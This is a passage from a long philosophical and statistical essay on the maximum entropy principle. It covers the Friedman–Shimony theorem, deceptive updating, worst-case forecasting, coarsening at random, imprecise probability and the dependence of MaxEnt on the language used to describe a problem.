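The probability of a 2 is therefore the geometric mean of the other two. A geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary average, so

p₂ ≤ (p₁ + p₃)/2 = (1 − p₂)/2,

and hence p₂ ≤ 1/3. Equality requires p₁ = p₃, which happens only when m = 2.

Now suppose that the person has some degree of belief in each value of m they might learn. By the law of total probability, their present probability for a 2 is the average of the probabilities they would have afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each value of m is:

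1/3 = Σ P(m) · P(2 given m).

(For continuous m, the sum becomes an integral.) Every probability on the right is below 1/3 except the one for m = 2, so their average can be 1/3 only if m = 2 has all the weight. This means that someone who claims to be ignorant about the die must already be certain that its expected value is 2.

A person who is unsure of the expected value, and thinks 1.5, 2 and 2.5 equally likely, expects to end up, on average, with a probability of .290 for a 2. By their own reckoning, their current probability of .333 is too high.

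The article assumed that one of the possible values equals the average of them all, as 2 does here. That isn't true of an ordinary die, which has no face with 3.5 spots. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) removed the assumption with a different proof. Whenever λ isn't zero, e^(λx)/Z curves upwards as a function of x. A weighted average of such curves also curves upwards, so it can't equal 1/6 at three or more points. The theorem therefore covers every quantity with at least three distinct values. It doesn't cover a coin, because with two outcomes the expected value determines both probabilities, and an even spread of opinion about the coin's bias causes no trouble.

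Starting from a non-uniform prior doesn't help either. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, notes Seidenfeld's emphasis that the same problem affects relative-entropy updating from other priors. In that case, the ratio of new to old probabilities curves upwards. If our person adopts the averaged distribution above, with .290 on the 2, updating on any expected value other than 2 will lower the probability of the 2 below .290.

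### Exchangeable priors

Seidenfeld built on the theorem to address Jaynes's own reading of the Brandeis problem, in which the constraint comes from the average of past rolls. A prior over sequences of rolls is *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its results. Exchangeability is a natural assumption for repeated rolls of the same die, and uncertainty about a fixed bias always produces it. Seidenfeld showed that no exchangeable model yields the MaxEnt predictions for the next roll.

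A single past roll shows why. If the three-sided die showed a 1, MaxEnt under the usual constraint rule makes the next roll certain to be a 1, so "1 then 2" has probability zero. If it showed a 2, the average is 2 and MaxEnt gives each face probability 1/3 on the next roll, so the probability of "2 then 1" is a third of the probability that the first roll is a 2. Exchangeability makes the two sequences equally probable, so the first roll must have had zero probability of being a 2. This contradicts a starting probability of 1/3 for each face. The same swapping argument works for longer runs, where it rules out every prior except those that give probability 1 to the die always landing on one of its extreme faces.

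With many rolls, an exchangeable prior can come close to MaxEnt, provided it allows only biases of the form e^(λx)/Z, as in Caticha's proposal. But by the Friedman–Shimony theorem, such a prior can't also give every face the same probability before the first roll unless it assigns probability 1 to the die being fair.

### The first exchanges

The engineers Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no difficulty. They observed that "I have no reason to choose one value over another" leads to the same distribution as "the expected value is the midpoint", and inferred that the two statements "say the same thing". Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this holds only for someone who has already accepted MaxEnt. Someone with positive information that a die's expected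 value is 2 knows more than someone who has never examined the die.

Friedman replied similarly to D. Gage and David Hestenes, who had derived the certainty about the expected value from the uniform prior. The prior does have an expected value of 2, but it doesn't follow that the person is certain this estimate is right. Friedman also tried weakening the evidence to place the expected value only within some interval. MaxEnt then selects the uniform distribution if the interval contains 2, and otherwise selects a distribution whose expected value is the end of the interval nearest to 2, so the probability of a 2 still can't rise.

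The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion that if successive rolls are independent, with probability 1/6 for every face, the long-run average will be 3.5 with probability 1. He regarded this as a sensible prediction from limited data, but one that might be wrong if the data left out something important, such as a weight inside the die.

Shimony replied by asking where such a weight might be. If a die's centre of mass could be anywhere inside the cube, only a thin set of positions would give a long-run average of exactly 3.5, because a die whose centre of mass lies nearer one face lands more often with the opposite face up. Being certain that the average is 3.5 therefore means assigning zero probability to nearly the whole interior, which is hard to see as a way of acknowledging ignorance.

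Hobson's assumption of independence has the same fault. Friedman pointed out that if some results come up much more often in a very long run, they will probably come up more often in later rolls too, so the rolls are not independent for someone unsure of the die's bias. Shimony added that data with no information about a link between trials don't rule one out. Jizba and Korbel later made much the same complaint about Shannon's entropy and interacting systems. I think the critics clearly have the better argument, at least for physical objects such as dice, which can be biased in many ways.

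### Deceptive updating

The theorem assumes that a person has degrees of belief about which expected value they will learn, but a defender of MaxEnt can refuse to have any. In *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011) therefore look for a fault that doesn't depend on such degrees of belief. They call an update rule *deceptive* if some event's probability can only move in one direction whenever the rule changes anything, so the person knows the direction in advance.

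Under the uniform distribution, an ordinary die has a 1/3 probability of landing on 3 or 4. MaxEnt lowers this probability to .280 when the expected value is set to 4.5 or 2.5. Every expected value other than 3.5 lowers it. This happens because moving probability from the middle faces to an end face shifts the expected value further than moving it between the middle faces, so MaxEnt takes some from the middle whether the expected value has to rise or fall.

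Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that this happens to any event that covers a consecutive run of values, but not all of them, and has the same average as the whole die. Another example is "2, 3, 4 or 5", whose probability can only fall from 2/3. They also prove that an event with a different average can't behave like this. A three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 4 has no such event. A 2 becomes more likely if the die's expected value turns out slightly below 7/3, and less likely if it turns out slightly above. The Friedman–Shimony theorem still applies to that die, so deceptiveness is the rarer and more serious defect. Gaifman and Vasudevan show that deceptiveness is always present when the news is about conditional probabilities, the kind Judy Benjamin receives.

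To explain what is wrong with a deceptive rule, they imagine an agent, Ann, who is about to read the expected value on a slip of paper. If she would pay to see it, she thinks it may change her beliefs. She knows any change will lower her probability for "3 or 4", so that probability must already be below 1/3. If she wouldn't pay even a trivial sum, she must be sure the slip says 3.5.

A pair of bets illustrates the same point. Before looking, Ann bets $1 on "3 or 4" at odds of 2 to 1, which are fair at a probability of 1/3. After looking, she bets $2 against "3 or 4" at whatever odds her new probability makes fair. Suppose the slip says 4.5. If the roll is a 3 or a 4, she wins $2 on the first bet and loses $2 on the second. Otherwise she loses $1 on the first and wins 78 cents on the second, for a net loss of 22 cents. If the slip says 3.5, she breaks even whatever the roll. She can never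 gain from the pair of bets, and she could have worked this out before accepting the first one.

Some philosophers reject arguments of this type because the bets are made at different times, and they think rationality governs only what a person believes at one time. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply with a version in which Ann accepts all the bets before looking at the slip. Some are conditional on what it says and are called off if it says something else. This version assumes that the conditional bets she will take already reflect her commitment to the update rule, which seems fair if she means to follow the rule.

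### Choosing which question to ask

Suppose that faces 1 to 6 of the die also carry a second set of numbers, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Ann can ask for the expected value of either set, but not both.

She can choose which way her probability for "2, 3, 4 or 5" will move by choosing which set to ask about. It can only fall from 2/3 if she asks about the first set, and it can only rise if she asks about the second, because faces 1 and 6 have the middle numbers in that set (4 and 3) and so can only lose probability. An answer of 4.5 changes it to .598 if she asked about the first set and .720 if she asked about the second.

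Gaifman and Vasudevan call such rules *shifty*. The defect matters for choosing a first prior as well as for revising one. A person who has no beliefs about the die yet, and plans to apply MaxEnt to whatever average they hear, has no earlier probability to bet on and so avoids Ann's losses. But like Ann, they know in advance which side of 2/3 their probability will fall on, and they can switch it to the other side by asking the other question. If the choice between the questions is arbitrary, it's difficult to treat the resulting number as the person's degree of belief about the die.

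### Jaynes's denial that a constraint is an event

Jaynes held that a constraint is not an event in the space of outcomes "or any other space", so on his view enlarging the space can't turn a constraint into something to condition on. Friedman and Shimony had themselves suggested that a defender might deny that such evidence has a well-defined probability, and Jaynes agreed: "Of course it cannot be". If the possible constraints have no probabilities, present belief can't be an average over them, and the proof fails at its second step.

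The argument from Ann's bets still holds against this reply, because it depends only on her recognising how her rule behaves and admitting that the slip might tell her something. To answer it, a defender has to restrict where MaxEnt applies, and Gaifman and Vasudevan think that Jaynes did so in practice. On their reading, he used MaxEnt only where the constraints reflect all the physical influences in an experiment, and the result is a hypothesis about the physical probabilities. A person conditions on outcomes until the evidence shows that the constraints omit some influence, and then discards the prior and chooses another with new constraints.

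Jaynes's remarks about real dice fit this reading. Makers hollow out the spots, so a face with more spots is slightly lighter. Opposite faces differ by one spot for 3 and 4, three for 2 and 5, and five for 1 and 6, and their probabilities should differ in the same proportions. The probabilities therefore rise in a straight line from 1 to 6. This is a physical reason to care about the expected number of spots, and no such reason applies to my imaginary second numbers.

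However, a straight line leaves "3 or 4" at exactly 1/3. Jaynes obtained a distribution that curves upwards by adding an assumption about how manufacturers make dice. Someone who accepts both assumptions already believes, before hearing any average, that "3 or 4" has a probability of at most 1/3, so the fall doesn't surprise them. Caticha's classification leads to a similar answer. The uniform distribution suits someone who doesn't know that the expected value matters, while someone who does know this should average over λ and begin below 1/3.

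This defence works, but it limits MaxEnt to people who already know a lot about what they are studying. If Ann knows only that somebody has written an average on a slip of paper, she has no reason to expect fewer 3s and 4s. Another problem is deciding when to discard a prior. Gaifman and Vasudevan describe someone who thinks a coin's tosses are independent, with a fixed probability of heads, and then sees 100 tosses that don't match it. Conditioning within that model never changes the forecast for the next toss, so the person has to judge whether the mismatch is large enough to start again with a new prior. Someone with a prior over the coin's possible biases would adjust the forecast gradually and wouldn't need a threshold for starting again.

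### Skyrms's space of sequences

Brian Skyrms tried in 1985 to show that MaxEnt is itself a case of conditioning. His method replaces the six outcomes with all sequences of N independent rolls, each sequence equally likely, and treats "the expected value is 5" as the event that the average of the sequence is close to 5. As N grows, the probabilities for a single roll, conditional on that event, approach the MaxEnt values of .021, .039, .072, .136, .255 and .478.

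Seidenfeld objected that Skyrms's construction works only because its prior is degenerate in the way the Friedman–Shimony theorem requires. The average of a long sequence of fair rolls is almost certain to be near 3.5, and the chance that 1,000 such rolls average 4.5 or more is below 1 in 10^77. As with the two tosses discussed earlier, observing such a run leaves the probability of each face at 1/6 for any roll outside it, so the construction is of little use for finding out whether a die is biased.

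Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that a probability of 1 in an infinite space doesn't exclude the alternatives, so the person can still respond to an expected value of 5 by conditioning on the sequences that fit it. Every enlarged space also implies some distribution over future evidence. The prior over outcomes, the update rule, and the prior over evidence constrain one another, so a person who fixes two of them can't freely choose the third. Yu concludes that the theorem is either harmless or a problem for every way of extending the space, in which case conditioning can't handle this kind of information.

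Yu is right that a probability of 1 doesn't make learning impossible, but the critics' complaint was about unwarranted confidence. A person with this prior should accept a bet at any odds that the die's long-run average is 3.5. The second argument treats all restrictions on the evidence as equal, but they differ a great deal. Yu compares this prior with a uniform prior over biases, which also gives each face a probability of 1/6 but leaves the expected value uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 around 3.5. Under the first prior, which treats the rolls as fair, the average of 1,000 rolls has a standard deviation of 0.05, which shrinks to zero as the sequence grows.

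Yu also considers an arbitrary rule that divides all the probability between the two whole numbers nearest the expected value, so that 2.4 puts .6 on the 2 and .4 on the 3. The rule is silly, but someone who follows it can regard the averages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as equally likely and still give each face 1/6, which MaxEnt doesn't allow.

Yu's better point is that MaxEnt treats information about the expected value and information about the variance in the same way, whereas someone who insisted on a uniform prior over each quantity might need two unrelated formulas. But a single prior over biases also handles both kinds of information, as long as it doesn't have to be uniform over every quantity.

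In *Updating, Supposing, and MAXENT* (1987), Skyrms found MaxEnt inadequate as a rule for learning and treated it instead as a rule for supposing. To suppose that a die's average is 4.5 is to ask what the chances would be if it were, without any evidence that it is. Used this way, MaxEnt moves from one set of chances to another, and our present beliefs need not be an average of what we would say under different suppositions. The distinction avoids both the theorem and Ann's losses, but it means giving up MaxEnt as an account of how evidence should change belief.

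### Doing without conditioning as a basic rule

A follower of Williamson might instead reject the demand that present beliefs equal the expected value of future ones. If beliefs at each time depend only on the evidence at that time, there is no general reason for them to meet this demand. On this view, Ann's uniform distribution was right when she had no evidence, and her later one is right now that she knows the average. This is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with Williamson's use of avoidable betting losses to support the three norms. A defender needs to explain why a loss Ann could foresee across two bets counts for less than one she could foresee in a single set of bets.

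Gaifman and Vasudevan acknowledge that conditioning has limits too. They cite Hilary Putnam's 1963 result against Rudolf Carnap's hope of deriving all learning from one original prior. Putnam used a prior of Carnap's type to define a pattern that the prior can't learn. However long the pattern continues, the prior never gives the next case that fits it a probability above 1/2. A person who eventually notices the pattern and comes to believe in it has changed their mind for a good reason, but not by conditioning. Gaifman and Vasudevan therefore take a position between Jaynes and the strict Bayesian. They accept that constraints can justify a change of belief and that new hypotheses sometimes force a person to abandon a prior, but they reject entropy as a general rule for either.

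## The case for using maximum entropy only within limits

Someone can reject maximum entropy (MaxEnt) as a general rule of belief and still consider it right for certain problems. In 1979 the mathematician Flemming Topsøe showed that the MaxEnt distribution is the safest forecast under one scoring rule. The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern have since worked out much of what this result does and doesn't justify.

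### The safest forecast for a die

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a die's expected value is 4.5. The forecaster states a probability q(x) for each face x and incurs a penalty of −log q(x), called the *logarithmic loss*, when face x comes up. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of that face and infinite if the forecaster ruled it out.

If they state the MaxEnt probabilities p*, their loss ranges from 2.91 nats for a one to 1.06 for a six. As in the earlier comparison of entropies, log p*(x) averages −H(p*) under any distribution that meets the constraint, so the expected loss is H(p*), or 1.614 nats, for *every* die with an expected value of 4.5.

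No other forecast comes with as good a guarantee. If the die's true probabilities happen to be p*, someone who states a different q has an expected loss of

−Σ p*(x) log q(x) = H(p*) + D(p*, q),

which is above 1.614 because the relative entropy is positive. So every rival forecast does worse than 1.614 against at least one die that fits the constraint.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe this as a game against an opponent who picks the die. If the opponent has to reveal the die first, the forecaster's best reply is to state the die's true probabilities, and the expected loss is the die's entropy. The opponent therefore picks the die with the greatest entropy. If the forecaster has to move first, they state p*. The loss is 1.614 in both cases. The same equality holds very generally when the set of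 permitted distributions is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

Gambling provides a reason to care about logarithmic loss. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) considers a gambler who spends all their capital on lottery tickets every round. Suppose the tickets are for faces of the die, and a winning ticket pays six times its price. If the gambler spends a fraction q(x) of their capital on face x, a roll of x multiplies the capital by 6q(x), and over many rolls the capital's growth rate approaches log 6 minus the expected logarithmic loss. With the MaxEnt fractions, the capital grows by about 20% a roll on any die that averages 4.5. With the "half on six" fractions, it grows by 34% a roll if the die behaves that way, but shrinks by 40% a roll if the die lands only on 4 and 5.

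*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) offers the same worst-case argument as a rationale for learning from limited observations. The guarantee then depends on the observed averages matching those of the distribution that produced the data, an assumption Uffink questioned. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should prepare for the worst case, and they point out that the conflict with Bayesian updating remains. A die's bias doesn't depend on the forecast, and someone with good evidence that few dice land only on 4 and 5 gives up some average accuracy by guarding against one that does.

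### Other ways of scoring forecasts

The safest forecast depends on the penalty. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each face's stated probability and its result, which is 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. For a die with an expected value of 4.5, the safest forecast under this score gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities that rise in a straight line: .024, .081, .138, .195, .252 and .310. The table compares this forecast with three others. The middle columns give the expected logarithmic loss against three dice that all average 4.5, and the last two give the greatest expected loss against any die with that average.

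| Forecast | Die is "half on six" | Only 4 and 5 | Only 1 and 6 | Greatest log loss | Greatest Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 | .833 |
| MaxEnt | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 | .823 |
| Half on six | 1.498 | 2.303 | 1.176 | 2.303 | 1.100 |
| Straight line | 1.711 | 1.505 | 1.942 | 1.942 | .776 |

The straight-line forecast leaves "3 or 4" at 1/3, so the fall that caused Ann's losses doesn't follow from the evidence about the die alone. It also depends on the choice of logarithmic loss. (For expected values above 4.67 or below 2.33 a straight line would need negative probabilities, and the safest Brier forecast then lowers "3 or 4" too.)

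A third penalty makes it even harder to treat the safest forecast as a belief. Suppose someone has to name one face of a three-sided die, numbered 1 to 3, and loses a point if they are wrong. If the die's expected value is 2.25, their safest strategy is to name 2 a third of the time and 3 the rest of the time. This makes them right five times in twelve on average, whatever the die's other properties. But nobody should adopt those fractions as degrees of belief, because they rule out a 1 and give an expected value of 2.67, which contradicts the evidence.

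Grünwald and Dawid define a separate entropy for each loss function, so that maximising the matching entropy leads to the safest act. This is useful to someone who knows how they will be scored. But it doesn't identify a single distribution that a person ought to believe, because the same evidence would require different beliefs for different loss functions.

The worst-case argument can also lead to a different forecast from MaxEnt under logarithmic loss if the permitted distributions don't form a convex set. In an example of Grünwald's, the probability of an event is known to be either 0.1 or 0.95. MaxEnt selects 0.1, which has the higher entropy. If the truth is 0.95, that forecast has an expected loss of 2.19 nats. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats in either case, so it is the safest choice. Williamson's norms also lead to 0.5.

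### Safe and unsafe predictions

In 2000 Grünwald suggested treating the MaxEnt distribution as "wrong yet useful", a reasonable guide to some questions about a die and a bad guide to others. Its predictions are certain to be correct when the constraint already fixes the answer. For example, if a casino charges $8 a roll and pays $2 a spot, the player's expected profit is $1 a roll for every die that averages 4.5 spots. Grünwald proves that, when the constraint is an expected value, this guarantee covers only the averages of quantities that equal a constant plus a multiple of the constrained quantity, which here is the number of spots.

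The player can work out that profit without MaxEnt. A less obvious case is the logarithmic loss of the MaxEnt forecast. This loss is also a constant plus a multiple of the number of spots, so a forecaster who uses MaxEnt knows what their average loss will be, even if every probability they state is wrong.

The probability of a six has no such guarantee. The MaxEnt estimate is .347, but a die that averages 4.5 can have any probability of a six from 0 to .7. Someone who relies on the estimate and pays $1 for a ticket worth $3 on a six expects to gain 4 cents on average, but will lose the dollar every time if the die never rolls a six.

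Predictions that depend on how people count the possibilities fall between these extremes. Suppose a machine pays $0, $1 or $2, with an expected payout of $1. Someone who applies MaxEnt to the three payouts gives each a probability of 1/3. Someone else imagines a hidden die with three faces that pay nothing, two that pay $1 and one that pays $2. They apply MaxEnt to the six faces and get a probability of .366 for a $1 payout.

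If physical symmetry makes one way of counting natural, as with the faces of a real die, Grünwald sees no problem. Otherwise he recommends giving equal weight to the possible values of the constrained quantity, here the payouts. Everyone then gets 1/3, however they picture the mechanism. A question about which hidden face came up still has no stable answer, and Grünwald thinks people should not use MaxEnt to answer it. This rule makes people agree about the payouts, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because equal weights are still an assumption about the machine.

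### The three prisoners

Conditioning also has limits. Three prisoners, Abe, Ben and Carl, know that two of them will die and one will go free. Abe thinks each is equally likely to go free. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, arguing that the answer can't tell him anything about his own fate because at least one of Ben and Carl is certain to die. The jailer names Ben. If Abe conditions on "Ben will die", only he or Carl can go free, and his chance of freedom rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had named Carl, so Abe could have predicted the rise before asking, much as Ann could predict that her probability for "3 or 4" would fall.

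Grünwald and Halpern trace the mistake to Abe's space of possibilities, which has three members, one for each prisoner who might go free. A larger space also includes what the jailer says. If Abe is to go free, the jailer can truthfully name either of the other two prisoners. Let r be the probability that the jailer names Ben in that case.

| Who goes free | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
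| Abe | Ben | r/3 |
| Abe | Carl | (1 − r)/3 |
| Ben | Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl | Ben | 1/3 |

Once the jailer names Ben, the first and last rows remain, and Abe's chance of freedom is r/(1 + r). If the jailer chooses between the two names by tossing a fair coin, r is 1/2 and Abe's chance is 1/3, so he has learned nothing about his own fate. If the jailer names Ben whenever he truthfully can, Abe's chance is 1/2. But if this jailer had named Carl, Abe would have been certain to die.

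Conditioning in the small space is correct when the message satisfies *coarsening at random*, which requires the probability of receiving the message to be the same in every situation where it is true. "Ben will die" is true if either Abe or Carl goes free. The jailer is certain to say it if Carl goes free, so the condition holds only if he is also certain to say it if Abe goes free. But then he would never say "Carl will die" when Abe goes free, and the condition would fail for that message.

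A different jailer satisfies it. Suppose he names one of the two condemned men at random, even if that man is Abe. He then names Ben with probability 1/2 whether Abe or Carl goes free, so Abe's chance of freedom does rise to 1/2 when he hears Ben's name. The jailer says the same thing in both stories, so a person can't tell how to respond from the message alone.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random is guaranteed only if no two possible messages can both be true. If two messages overlap and each sometimes arrives, the condition fails unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1.

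Medical researchers often have to assume the condition. If some patients leave a trial of a blood pressure drug, the researchers have no final measurement for them. Treating the data as coarsened at random means assuming that the drug affected these patients the same way it affected those who stayed. An earlier result by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins implies that the observations alone can never refute this assumption when there are finitely many possible observations.

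### Relative entropy in the larger space

Relative-entropy updating does worse. Suppose someone thinks that rain and high wind tomorrow are independent and each have a probability of .5, so the probability of both is .25. A forecaster is about to announce either 70% for each or 30% for each, with equal probability. Relative-entropy updating keeps rain and wind independent, so the probability of both becomes .49 after one announcement and .09 after the other. These average .29, but if the person were conditioning in a larger space that included the announcements, the average would have to equal their present probability of .25.

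Grünwald and Halpern show that such conflicts are typical. They consider two possible messages, each giving new probabilities for the same two overlapping events. Relative-entropy updating can match conditioning in the larger space for both messages only if, in each, adjusting one event's probability already brings the other to the required value, which makes the message in effect a case for Jeffrey's rule. "Rain 70%, wind 50%" is such a message for this person. These messages form a set of measure zero, so a message whose two percentages were drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being one.

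This is stronger evidence against relative entropy than the Friedman–Shimony theorem in one way, because it needs only two messages about ordinary probabilities and no expected values. But it assumes that conditioning in the larger space gives the correct answer, an assumption Jaynes would have rejected. The earlier exception for averages of large samples also still applies.

Building the larger space can be impractical. If each of 100 people may or may not have a disease, the small space already has 2^100 members. People also often can't list the possible messages until one arrives. Adam Grove and Halpern faced this difficulty when they built a larger space for Judy Benjamin's radio message. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that ignoring the extra information is often better than updating in the small space. If Abe ignores the jailer, he keeps his probability of 1/3, which is correct on average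 over the jailer's answers for every value of r.

### Keeping every distribution that fits

Another response to incomplete evidence is to keep every distribution consistent with it instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this *imprecise probability*. For someone who knows only that a die averages 4.5, the probability of a six is the range from 0 to .7, and the probability of "3 or 4" is the range from 0 to .75, because these ranges cover all the distributions with that average.

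The approach is invariant because redescribing the die, or changing the coordinates of a continuous quantity, only relabels the members of the set. It also does not require deciding which possibilities deserve equal weight. Grünwald showed in 2000 that if no way of counting the possibilities is better than any other, MaxEnt, which picks a single distribution, gives a stable answer only where all the distributions in the set already agree. Halpern and Daphne Koller proved a related theorem that a method whose answers never depend on the representation can infer almost nothing beyond what the constraints imply.

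The person loses usable predictions. A range from 0 to .7 doesn't settle whether to buy the $3 ticket on a six, and new evidence can make a range wider. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, illustrates this effect, known as *dilation*, with two yes-or-no quantities. Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of patients recover from an illness. A test shows whether a patient has a certain gene, but the doctor doesn't know how common the gene is or how it relates to recovery. Before the test, the probability of recovery is exactly 0.9. Whether the result is positive or negative, some distributions in the set then make recovery certain and others make it impossible, so the range becomes 0 to 1. Abe faces a milder version if he knows nothing about r, since his chance of freedom goes from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 0 and 1/2, whichever name he hears.

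A person can keep the set of distributions as their belief and still use one distribution to act on. If they want the best guarantee under logarithmic loss, they will choose the MaxEnt forecast, without having to believe it. Grünwald (2016) generalises this idea. He starts from the set, selects a "pragmatic" distribution, and states which predictions it is safe for. In the game-show version of the prisoners puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Assuming that the host tosses a fair coin when he has a choice may be wrong, but it doesn't harm the contestant's decision. If r is the probability that he opens that particular door when he has a choice, the chance that the prize is behind the contestant's own door is r/(1 + r). This never exceeds 1/2, so switching is never the worse choice.

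The pragmatic choice for the doctor is to ignore the gene and keep using 0.9. This is safe if the doctor makes the same bet on every patient's recovery, because the average result will be exactly what 0.9 leads them to expect. It becomes unsafe if the stakes depend on the test result, because the largest bets may then be on the patients least likely to recover.

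## Why the answer depends on the language

Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities requires a list of them. That list depends on the language used to describe the problem, so MaxEnt can give different probabilities to two people who know the same things but describe them differently. Whether this counts against the principle depends on whether a choice of language can ever be a good reason to believe something.

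### Colours and birds

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider an object about which someone knows nothing. If the person's only descriptive word is "colourful", there are two possibilities, and MaxEnt gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, there are eight possible combinations, including no colour at all. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is now 7/8. With ten colour words it would be 1,023/1,024, and the person would be almost certain that an unseen object is colourful only because their language has more words for colours.

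Adding words to a language does not by itself cause the problem. If the person learns the word "heavy", each of the two original possibilities splits in two, and the probability of "colourful" stays at 1/2. Williamson cites a general result that, for a large class of premises, adding predicates to a language does not change the conclusions. The problem comes from a definition that ties an old word to new ones, which here splits "colourful" into seven cases but leaves "not colourful" as one.

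The same thing can happen when there is some evidence. Suppose someone hears that half of all birds fly, and wants the probability that a particular creature is a bird. If their basic terms are "bird" and "flies", there are four possibilities. Giving each a probability of 1/4 satisfies the evidence and has the highest entropy, so the MaxEnt probability of "bird" is 1/2. But they could also use the terms "bird" and "flying bird". A flying bird must be a bird, which leaves three possibilities: a flying bird, a flightless bird, and something else. Giving each 1/3 also satisfies the evidence, and "bird" now has a probability of 2/3. The only difference is that the first language divides the non-birds into those that fly and those that don't.

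If the two speakers learn that 90% of birds fly, their probabilities that the creature is a bird become .409 and .581. They now disagree about whether it is probably a bird, and neither has any evidence to offer the other.

### Seidenfeld's fourteen cells

*What You See Is What You Get* (Paris, 2014) recounts a similar case that Teddy Seidenfeld constructed for a die. Someone looking at a rolled die sees the top face and one or two of the side faces. They can describe the result by the number on top alone, which gives six possibilities. They can also record whether that number is smaller than, equal to or greater than the total on the visible side faces.

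Opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so some combinations can't occur. With a 1 on top, the lowest side face is a 2, so the top number is always smaller. With a 3 on top, the view may include just a 1, or a 1 and a 2, or just a 5, so all three comparisons are possible. This leaves fourteen cells. The table shows how they divide among the top faces and the probabilities MaxEnt assigns to them.

| Top face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
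|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MaxEnt over six faces | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 |
| MaxEnt over fourteen cells | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |
| Fourteen cells, expected value 3.5 | .113 | .191 | .242 | .136 | .172 | .145 |

Neither description contains any information about how the die is weighted, yet under the finer one a 3 is three times as likely as a 1. Imposing the same constraint in both languages doesn't make the answers agree. Requiring an expected value of 3.5 changes nothing over six faces, because the uniform distribution already has that average. Over fourteen cells, it lowers the average from 3.93 to 3.5, but a 3 is still more than twice as likely as a 1.

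### Ten heads in a row

The choice of list also affects whether a person can learn from experience. Someone who treats the sequences of eleven coin tosses as the basic possibilities gives each sequence the same probability. After ten heads in a row, they still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, so they learn nothing from the past, as in the earlier case of 100 objects that were all U.

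Someone else might take the basic possibilities to be the total number of heads, from 0 to 11. They give each total a probability of 1/12 and divide it equally among the sequences that produce that total. Only one sequence has eleven heads, so it gets the full 1/12. Ten heads and then a tail is one of eleven sequences with ten heads, so it gets 1/132. After ten heads, the probability of another is therefore 11/12.

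A uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the same answer. If p is the chance of heads, the prior probability of n heads in a row is the integral of pⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of eleven heads, 1/12, by that of ten heads, 1/11, gives 11/12.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this choice when he tried to construct a logic of induction. He called a full account of which individuals have which properties a *state-description*, and an account of only how many have them a *structure-description*. Equal weights for state-descriptions correspond to the person who never learns. Carnap preferred equal weights for structure-descriptions, and in 1952 he placed both options on a continuum. As Williamson presents it, after h heads in k tosses the probability of another head is

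(h + λ/2) / (k + λ),

where λ can be anything from zero to infinity. It works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses, half of them heads.

| λ | After 10 heads in 10 tosses | After 100 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (equal weights for totals) | .917 | .990 |
| 10 | .750 | .955 |
| 100 | .545 | .750 |
| Infinite (equal weights for sequences) | .500 | .500 |

Williamson complains that Carnap gave little concrete guidance on choosing λ. It's hard to see how Carnap could have derived a value from ignorance alone, because λ expresses how much someone expects one toss to resemble another. Setting λ to infinity means assuming independence by default, which defenders of MaxEnt count as common sense. That assumption suits unrelated things, such as the weather and a stranger's shoe size, better than repeated tosses of one coin.

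Priors that allow learning also depend on the language. Halpern and Koller note that most of the standard problems with MaxEnt already arise for someone who simply conditions a uniform prior. Suppose a person starts with a uniform prior over the proportions of each type of object, then sees ten objects, all red. If they classify objects as red or not red, the probability that the next one is red is 11/12. If they classify them as red, blue, green or colourless, it is 11/14. But evidence can shrink the disagreement if the prior allows learning. After 1,000 red objects, the two probabilities are .999 and .997.

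Williamson avoids this problem by handling learning from samples separately from the logic. A person first uses statistics to find a confidence interval for the coin's chance of heads, then takes the value in that interval closest to 1/2 as their degree of belief in heads. If the interval runs from .7 to .8, their degree of belief is .7. This lets them learn without assuming that the order of the tosses never matters. However, the result depends on the confidence level they choose. After ten heads in ten tosses, the usual exact 95% interval starts at .69 and the 99% interval at .59, so the degrees of belief of two people using the same method could differ by .1.

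### What Halpern and Koller proved

Halpern and Koller address whether a better rule could avoid the problem in these examples, and their answer covers a very broad class of rules. A rule, in their sense, selects some or all of the distributions that satisfy the constraints, and its conclusions are whatever holds in every distribution it selects. MaxEnt selects one, while *entailment*, which is ordinary deduction about probabilities, selects them all. A rule is *essentially entailment* if it never narrows the range that the constraints allow for a probability, except perhaps by leaving out the endpoints.

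Halpern and Koller first consider adding a statement that links old terms to new ones without restricting the old ones. For example, "Colourful means red, blue or green" leaves open whether the object is colourful. A rule is *robust* if such additions never change its conclusions about the old terms. They prove that every robust rule is essentially entailment.

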